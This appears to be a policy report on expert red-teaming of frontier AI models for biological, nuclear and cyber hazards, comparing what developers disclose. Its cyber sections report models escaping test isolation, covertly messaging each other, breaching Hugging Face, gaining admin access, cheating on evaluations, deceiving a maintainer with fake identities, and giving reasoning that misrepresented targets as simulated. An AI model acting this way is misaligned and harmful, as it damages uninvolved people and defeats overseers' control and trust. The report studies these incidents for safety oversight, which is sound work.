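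Not every developer reported expert red-teaming in 2025, and the public evidence does not settle whether several developers report it today. Outsiders cannot check whether every developer conducts it, because a company may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. This matters for the state of the art because the European Commission can demand a developer's records, but a competitor who wants to learn from a good exercise has only the published version.

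### What has changed since 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes the company's first large exercise of this kind, a six-month biology project that included more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts. Anthropic treated the project as a trial run for other fields and estimated that each would need 100 hours or more.

The 150 hours average about six hours a week over six months. The total is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't state how many experts shared the work. Three people could have spent 50 hours each, or fifteen could have spent ten. It also isn't clear whether an hour-long session with two people counts as one hour or two.

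Anthropic found that the models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed biological knowledge at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas but frequent in some, and larger models seemed better at it. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology compared with internet access alone. It considered the effect small but growing, and expected serious risk within two to three years. It withheld the details as too sensitive, briefed governments, changed how it trained its models, and added filters to its public model.

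That comparison with the internet was a judgement, because the report describes no group of people who worked without the model. Anthropic called an experiment with such a group very important to run repeatedly, and two years later it had run one. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. None of the other six developers the institute compared reported such a trial.

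The consequences of testing also became more formal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The model had done better on evaluations, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training to develop CBRN weapons. This fits the 2023 forecast fairly well. But Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement, and failing to rule out a danger is a weaker finding than showing that it exists.

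By 2026 the expert panels were producing scores. *Section 2*, a third-party web summary, reports that more than a dozen experts assessed Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model that preceded Mythos 5, and gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time but could not be relied on for new insights. In a separate trial, participants who used the model to write a virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

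These numbers would be most useful if readers could compare them across models. But two months later, in the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic gave neither the size of its red-team panels nor their median rating. It reported that chemists rated the model's help higher than "the bio median" without giving that median. The exercises have become more elaborate since 2023, but the reporting on them has not steadily improved.

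### Biology and chemistry side by side

The table compares the 2023 exercise with the work on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5 has two columns because Anthropic used experts in two ways. Expert panels probed the model and rated the help it gave. In the uplift trials, people tried to complete a task with the model, and outside experts graded their work.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 panels | Anthropic, Mythos 5 uplift trials | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
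|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | Not stated | Not stated | Biology: five teams of three. Chemistry: ten people | Not stated |
| Qualifications | "Top biosecurity experts" | Biological defence specialists; expert chemists | Biology: a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled model user per team. Chemistry: PhD chemists | Not stated |
| Inside or outside | Not stated | Both; Deloitte ran an outside panel | Participants not stated; graders from outside | SecureBio from outside; inside not stated |
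| Time | More than 150 hours over six months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model and access | Version not stated; secure interface without public monitoring | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version, with web search and research tools | Same as the panels | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, filters off; two versions with safeguards |
| What testers or graders scored | Ability to give harmful biological information | Uplift and feasibility, on a rubric | Uplift, on the same rubric | Benchmarks; scoring of manual work not stated |
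| Baseline without the model | Not stated | Not stated | Biology: not stated. Chemistry: three people with internet only | Not stated for manual work |
| What was published | General findings | Strengths, weaknesses and some ratings | Summary results | Benchmark scores and one expert comment |
| What the result decided | Changes to training and filters | Counted for and against the higher danger level | Counted mainly against the higher danger level | No stated effect on the danger level |

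The rows for the number of experts, the time they spent and the baseline without the model are nearly empty. Only the oldest exercise has a figure for hours, though in 2023 Anthropic described long hours as necessary to do this work properly. Without these numbers, nobody can begin to compare developers to see whether more hours or more experts would have changed the findings.

The rows on model access are more complete, and they show that the two companies have converged. Both gave testers a helpful-only model, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. But Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of harmful or ambiguous biology tasks, though it thinks this did not affect its conclusions. A regulator who required a helpful-only model would therefore also need some evidence that the model was in fact helpful-only.

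### What a reader learns about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card is long but contains little detail on the company's biology work. The company uses two danger levels. A model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the whole engineering process without a human.

OpenAI tested Astra for the High level with four benchmarks on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra scored above the warning threshold on three of them, if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI used four other benchmarks for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI concluded from these scores that it should treat Astra as High but not Critical. It lists red-teaming as part of the evidence, but it doesn't report what the red-teaming found or explain what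 finding would have changed the result.

SecureBio had access to versions of Astra with and without safeguards, and its work covered biological knowledge, longer tasks, refusals and "manual evaluation". The card reports only one judgement by SecureBio's experts. On a benchmark about evading the screening of DNA orders, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. The experts reviewed the answer and doubted its efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether it would work in practice.

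That is useful because it shows an expert correcting a benchmark that was too generous. But reviewing an answer is grading rather than red-teaming. SecureBio's virologists question models by hand in some assessments and may well have done so here, but readers can't tell from the card whether they did, or whether they found anything.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations to test its safeguards by looking for jailbreaks. The testers could see at which stage the system had blocked a request, so they could search more systematically than an ordinary user. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required that it open up content the company's policies block and that the model remain capable while jailbroken. For cyber, OpenAI measured the second condition with a benchmark of software exploits, but it doesn't describe an equivalent for biology or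 state whether any of the testers were biologists. The result is therefore evidence that skilled people found no severe jailbreak under these conditions, but it doesn't show that a virologist tried to find one.

OpenAI doesn't give the number, qualifications or hours of the people who probed the model on biology, which is odd because it counts almost every other group of experts. It reports that 36 virologists supplied the human scores for one benchmark, and that 19 and 12 scientists with PhDs supplied them for two others. It surveyed 14 outside experts about thresholds and brought 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on threats. It also estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. A company has good reasons to withhold what its testers asked, and OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards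 for that purpose, but it is hard to see how knowing the number of testers would help an attacker.

### What a reader learns about Mythos 5

In the best-documented exercise in the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gave six teams the harmless task of designing a way to protect rice against an imagined engineered strain of a plant disease. Each team consisted of a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. Independent experts graded the plans.

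The purpose was to see whether the model could replace rare expertise, which is the concern behind Anthropic's higher danger level, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team develop a new chemical or biological weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise need. The lower level, CB-1, covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. A protective task avoids producing a dangerous plan and lets the company publish more about the task.

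Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic said this suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge" and called it the strongest single sign of CB-2 abilities in its tests.

Because the card gives the design, a reader can check how much the result supports. Suppose that, with the model's help, specialists and generalists really are equally good. Then every order of the six teams is equally likely, and the chance that generalists take the first two places is

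(3/6) × (2/5) = 1/5

So the result would be unsurprising if the groups did not differ, which agrees with Anthropic's reading. It would be less likely if specialists still had a large advantage. But with only six teams, chance could easily have hidden a modest one.

A bigger problem is that every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have had an advantage without it, or that the model removed that advantage. The task may have suited general microbiologists, or the generalist teams may have had better partners. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. Compared with two days of work, that is a speed-up of about 36 times, or 18 if one counts both members of the team and assumes the estimate was for one person. But the graders made this estimate from reading the plans, and nobody measured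 how long the work takes without a model.

The chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, all working alone. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" from the model. Even a trial this small could show a clear difference, since the probability of all seven outscoring all three by chance is 1 in 120. But the card doesn't give the individual scores or a statistical test, so readers can't check whether the uplift was statistically significant.

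In biology, the trial had five teams and no stated control group. Participants reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in all of their plans. The expert red-teamers had guided the model through catastrophic scenarios and then rated the scenarios as largely feasible themselves. The two results don't contradict each other, because the people and tasks differed. But plans that looked feasible to their makers deserve less weight than plans that someone else has tried to find flaws in.

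The panels described how the model behaves over a long collaboration, which a benchmark probably would not have done. Experts found that it was excellent at bringing together published research but rarely had a new idea they considered sound. It gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions, and it stated numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up. Deloitte's panel noticed that the model often detected a flaw that testers had planted in a request but carried out the request anyway. A fixed list of questions with correct answers would hardly reveal this behavior.

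Based partly on these observations, Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because of its weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. It listed the red-teamers' opinion that this was the strongest model they had evaluated as one of the reasons against that conclusion. It called the decision "much less clear" than for previous models, and gave Fable 5 new filters that pass requests about frontier biology to an older model.

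*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow a system card from measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. On red-teaming, the Mythos 5 card comes much closer to meeting that test than the Astra card does. But it lacks the most important link, a score or rule connecting what the experts saw to the decision that CB-2 had not been reached. Another company with the same evidence could have decided that CB-2 had been reached without contradicting anything in the card.

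There are also two reasons to be careful with the experts' negative findings. First, Anthropic expects that better prompting and software around the model would remove some of the weaknesses, such as invented citations. A weakness that a more skilled user could work around is poor evidence that the model is safe. Second, nobody built or tested the designs in a laboratory before release. The experts judged only whether a plan looked workable, which is usually as far as a responsible exercise can go with weapons.

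Detailed reports can still omit test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, one commentator contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages Anthropic published for an earlier model. He complained that both companies described tests without publishing the results, and that Google did so more often.

### Nuclear hazards

A university virologist can judge most of what a model writes about viruses, because most virology is published. In the United States, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design by default, whoever produces it, and people who learned it at work must keep it secret after they leave. A nuclear physicist without clearance may therefore not know whether a model's answer is right, and one with clearance who does know can't tell the developer, because even marking the answer correct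 would confirm a secret.

Only a government can supply fully qualified testers for weapon design, and it has to limit what it tells the developer afterwards. Anthropic's arrangement with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, reflects both constraints. They have worked together since early 2024, and Anthropic set out the terms in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. The NNSA evaluates the models and returns only high-level metrics and guidance, which Anthropic uses to develop safeguards. Anthropic does not publish the results.

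In August 2025 the two announced one product of this work, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. It was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. That figure doesn't measure how much a model without the classifier could help someone build a weapon. A reader can't tell whether the agency's experts found a danger that the classifier now covers, or found little and built it as a precaution.

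System cards add almost no information about nuclear hazards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for radiological and nuclear risks, but the contents list puts it on the same page as the headings for chemical risks and biological evaluations, so the text can't be longer than a page. The summary of findings for Mythos 5 covers autonomy, chemistry and biology, but not nuclear hazards. OpenAI assigned Astra danger levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for nuclear hazards.

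Government experts also help in fields where knowledge is not secret by default. The Opus 4.6 card's biological results include red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that national security was well suited to such cooperation because governments know the threats. It also wanted impartial third parties that could handle sensitive information to carry out evaluations as intermediaries between companies and the state.

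The nuclear arrangement creates a difficulty for a European regulator that testing in biology and chemistry doesn't. The Commission can ask Anthropic for its records, but under this arrangement Anthropic holds only the summary that an American agency chose to give it. The Commission could appoint its own experts, but France is the only EU member state with nuclear weapons, so it is the obvious place to find people who know how they work. Those people would be bound by French secrecy rules.

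Some nuclear hazards don't involve secret information, though. Spreading radioactive material with a conventional explosive, for example, requires no knowledge of how a warhead works. Hospitals, reactor operators and radiation-protection agencies employ people who understand radioactive sources and their effects. A developer could have these people red-team a model for radiological hazards and report the exercise as it would one on chemistry, leaving only weapon design to the government.

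## How developers use experts on cyber hazards

Experts who red-team a model for cyber hazards can try the attack, whereas those who test it for help with weapons can usually judge only whether a plan looks workable. Cyber testers set up a simulated network, tell the model to break in, and see whether it gets a file it shouldn't be able to reach. The model can work alone, typing commands into a computer, reading the output and typing the next commands, for hours if necessary.

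Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine, and the model has to find a weakness in the machine and retrieve the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where an attacker has to complete many steps in order.

A success in such a test is hard to dispute. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest danger level for cyber, after the model broke through the protections of a web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 and biological weapons, by contrast, rested on ratings that could have supported either conclusion. But a null result is as hard to interpret in cyber as in biology.

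### The expert's part

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI started by probing models in a chat, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and now also runs cyber ranges. With each step, the specialists' work shifted further from questioning the model to building tests for it.

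Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests unreleased models for several developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. To build the scenario, the engineers had to invent the company, simulate its systems and choose a name that no real firm was using. Builders also have to make sure that the model can solve the task by the intended route, because otherwise a failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

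Before a run, experts decide which tools the model gets, whether the developer's filters are on, and how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it may use. These choices are how experts do elicitation in cyber tests. AISI found in research with Irregular that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

After a cyber test, someone has to read the log, because a captured flag shows that the model obtained the answer but not how. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software can do only part of the reading. Irregular explains that the log of a cyber test is full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alerts about most of what the model was supposed to do.

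Judging how closely the simulated network resembles a real one probably takes the most experience. AISI's ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Someone who has broken into well-guarded networks for a living can say how much easier these conditions make the task, which can't be determined from the score alone.

It is debatable how much of this is expert red-teaming. A specialist who reads a log, sees where the model got stuck and changes the tools or instructions for the next attempt is adapting to the model, as a virologist does in conversation with it. But if she only starts a hundred identical runs and counts the captured flags, she is running a benchmark, even if she is an expert at breaking into networks.

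### What AISI published about Mythos Preview and Astra

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview is among the best-described cyber exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The figure is an average over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

The harder test was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

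AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not prove the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network.

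The tests soon became too easy. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's May results, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newest models exceeded that faster trend. A test range that a protocol fixed in January could therefore be too easy to be useful by summer.

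AISI reports the number of attempts, so a reader can check whether chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 successes. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts were bound to succeed, the newer version would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. The improvement on this range could easily be luck, though the first success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely.

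Even AISI's own scores may not be comparable across reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI may have changed the tasks or run the model again since April. Someone who compared Mythos Preview's April score of 73 per cent with GPT-5.5's 71.4 would wrongly rank Mythos Preview higher.

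In September 2026 AISI published a test of how often GPT-6 Astra would launch supply-chain attacks on systems nobody had asked it to attack. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other people install. AISI ran the test in simulation and found that Astra engaged in such attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models.

In another simulation, Astra did better than an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included reading colleagues' messages with a borrowed credential and bypassing a safeguard on a production system. Both results can be true because a model may behave better in some settings than in others. A developer that published only one of them would give readers the wrong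 idea.

### Comparing the exercises

Much of what outsiders know about how Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular run cyber tests comes from statements the companies made after tests went wrong in July 2026. The table draws on those statements, mainly Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and on AISI's April evaluation.

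| | Anthropic, tests before release | OpenAI, ExploitGym tests in July 2026 | AISI, Mythos Preview | Irregular, tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expertise | Own staff and outside partners; qualifications not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI, cybersecurity and evaluation theory |
| Time | 10 to 34 hours per run in the runs that went wrong | About 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the runs | Not stated; a person would need about 20 hours for the range | Usually 48 to 72 hours for a whole round |
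| Model version | Safety training kept, misuse filters off | Mainly an internal research model, with reduced safeguards | Preview version announced on 7 April | The model due for release and at least one for comparison |
| Computing budget | Not stated | Very large for the agents behind the incident | Up to 50 million tokens per task run and 100 million per range attempt | Not stated |
| What was published | Benchmark results, incident reports and one full transcript | Incident reports | Success rates, steps completed, budgets and limitations | One scenario in outline and a statement on the incidents |

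None of the organizations reports how many experts took part, not even AISI, which reports far more than the others about the model's working conditions. The companies also tested a different version of the model for cyber than is usual for biology. Anthropic removed the filters for its cyber tests but did not use a helpful-only model, so the model could still have refused.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but a customer list doesn't show which Gemini model Irregular tested, or how. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* is more specific about Google's competitors, naming OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* mentions the firm's own system for scoring task difficulty. When one firm tests rival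 models, its results may be more comparable than those of two in-house teams, but its mistakes can affect several developers at once.

### Incidents in outside test environments

Irregular's capture-the-flag environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the models were told this in their instructions, but the connection was open by mistake. After OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, across six runs, in which a model got into a real organisation's systems.

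Three models reached real systems without having to break out of a contained environment. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

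OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, for the same reason. According to The Record, Meta confirmed that Irregular was also involved in an incident with Meta's model. Irregular told The Record that the developers' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

Irregular blamed a human oversight. Its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real domain. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's figure was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Neither rate is reassuring, because a round of testing involves thousands of simulations and a single bad run can damage an uninvolved business.

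Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three fictional scenarios. Irregular may mean only the case of the matching name, which its statement focuses on, but that leaves the other two largely unexplained. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details on what Irregular had fixed. One security executive told The Record that Irregular's statement was "full of excuses".

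Anthropic later corrected its account because its search had missed a set of transcripts, including some from a fourth incident in January 2026 that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. After rerunning parts of the transcripts, the company concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have made the same mistake with Mythos 5. An expert who reads logs therefore has to compare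 a model's explanations with its actions, which the people who trained the model had trouble doing under time pressure.

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs. It has since added live monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. Irregular switched off the affected test and expanded its manual review. It plans to agree each set-up in writing with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run.

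AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its range to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but he refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

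Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, which overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent and the rate is hard to generalise. AISI also admits that faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. A general security alert revealed the problem after three days. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring, finer control over network access and checks that the intended solution works, and it will require a reason each time a test gets internet access.

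### The escape from OpenAI's own environment

The incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July was more serious because the models broke through the isolation themselves. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks, in its own research environment. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

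The tasks were part of the problem. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents kept looking for solutions elsewhere. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating but reasoned that the scoring software would reject it. The software would have accepted it, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

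In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. Testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

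OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It is building more isolated environments, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, look into the incident on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

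### No shared rule on isolation

Irregular intended to isolate its tests but did not verify that they were isolated. AISI deliberately left the internet connection open. OpenAI isolated its agents but let them use a service that had its own route to the internet. No common rule covered how to isolate such a test or who should check the isolation before it began.

AISI writes that its choices to allow open internet access and disable filters had been common practice in tests of frontier models. So an organisation could follow common practice and still run an unsafe test. AISI had once judged the risk acceptable, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

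Irregular argues that some tests need internet access, since real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic likewise wants a discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A rule would have to state when access is justified and what barriers must then be in place, rather than simply ban it.

Work on such rules had begun before the incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and on workshops held in late 2025. In August OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, grants internet access and decides when a test must stop. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing. Both organisations' practices had just failed, which gives them relevant experience, but they also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

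### Whether cyber is the more mature field

Cybersecurity already has some of what a common protocol needs. In a penetration test, a client hires specialists to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Such tests have been done for decades, and European law requires some financial firms to undergo them. Testers are used to agreeing in writing which systems they may attack, when they must stop and whom to call if something breaks.

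Cyber tests are also easier to score, because testers can usually agree on whether a model captured the flag, whereas virologists may disagree about how dangerous an answer is. AISI runs the same tasks on models from different developers. Together with its American counterpart, it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. The industry has also made cyber a priority. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the Frontier Model Forum's first report on applying safety frameworks to a single area of risk.

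The rules of penetration testing were written for testing networks. In an ordinary penetration test, a professional under contract attacks a network so that the client can learn about it. When the test is of a model, the testers built the network and know its weaknesses, and they want to learn about the attacker. Rules about scope work only if the attacker understands and obeys them. AISI's instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but didn't explain how the agents should use the internet. A human consultant would not normally need to be told not to deceive a stranger to finish an exercise.

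Penetration testing also has no rule for how many tokens to give a model or how to treat a flag the model obtained by cheating. A penetration tester's client wants to know about one network, but a developer has to draw conclusions about networks that nobody simulated.

Cyber is therefore ahead in scoring results, but not clearly ahead in eliciting a model's abilities or containing it. The established rules of penetration testing could still have helped. Any penetration tester would recognise the items on OpenAI's August list, such as scope, credential handling, stop conditions and incident notification. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated clearly what they could attack, and in reruns Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made no meaningful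 difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A protocol for testing such models needs technical barriers as well as written rules.

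## How far team, time and instructions change the result

Developers rarely report how many experts red-teamed a model, how long they worked or what instructions they had. Leaving this out is a problem only if these choices change what the experts find. If ten biologists with a vague briefing found the same dangers as thirty with a precise one, a regulator could ignore the difference.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the composition of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence the outcome, including which risks the exercise covers. But the studies it cites don't compare teams of experts on weapons or cyberattack. Its source on the number of rounds is a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues about defences that fail when people attack over several turns of a conversation. The paper gives a good reason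 to let testers follow up on an answer, but it doesn't show that the third week of an exercise finds more than the second.

On tools, the Safety Report cites HarmBench, a framework for automated red-teaming, and JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks. These seem to fit the wording of the previous edition better, because the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) referred to "auxiliary or automation tools", which help the tester, whereas the new edition refers to tools that the model can use. Cyber testing provides more direct evidence that a model's resources affect the result, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit.

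### Who is on the team

On team composition and instructions, the Safety Report relies on *STAR* (2024), which describes a method for covering a risk area evenly. Software fills in a template to give each tester a different target, such as a demographic group defined by race, gender or both. The trial covered hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. For these harms, a tester's own background may matter as much as formal training, and *STAR* notes that very few red-teaming reports document testers' backgrounds. Majumdar and colleagues write that many red-teamers lack training outside their technical field. None of this evidence shows how the results of a team of virologists would differ from those of a team of chemists.

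*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a review of published exercises, found that subject specialists, academics and company staff prioritised different risks than crowdworkers did and explored them in more detail. But crowdworkers had a fixed time or number of tasks and used the model through an ordinary interface, while experts sometimes got a version without safeguards. The review therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of better access.

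The most useful evidence on specialists comes from an exercise in which they attacked a real computer network instead of an AI model. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the professionals together found 49 distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities. Each found between 3 and 13, so even the most successful found only about 27 per cent of the total. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

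Every professional found at least one critical flaw, so a client who had hired any one of them would have learned that the network was unsafe. But the client would have missed at least 36 of the 49 flaws, and whom it hired would have determined which ones. Because so many of the flaws were found by only one person, another tester would probably have found something new.

The time participants spent actively working did not correlate with their success, but this doesn't show that time is unimportant. Participants kept submitting vulnerabilities throughout the time they had, so a shorter exercise would have found fewer. The researchers also measured active time by typing, which missed some of their work. Some participants started an automatic scan and came back later for the results, and one did a lot of reconnaissance before receiving a machine to work on. The result is therefore a reason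 to distrust hours as a measure of effort.

How well this carries over to AI models depends on the type of test. A model's safeguards, like a network, may have many separate weaknesses, and different people will find different ones. Capability red-teaming may depend less on who takes part, because if a model can reliably explain a dangerous technique, most competent specialists who ask about it will notice.

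### What the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions with AI models in place of human testers. They started from five briefings that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and KAIST, a Korean university, had written for people. A language model rewrote each briefing for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) and three levels of precision, which produced 45 briefings. For physical harm, the least precise version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the most precise also asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

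An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each briefing, and an automated method refined them for use against five models with published weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave a usable result. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the briefing | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
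| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The largest difference in results was between briefings with and without examples, but the examples may not have caused it. Whether a briefing contained examples or a definition depended on which of the five original briefings it came from, and those originals differed in many other ways. The experimenters controlled only the kind of harm and the level of precision.

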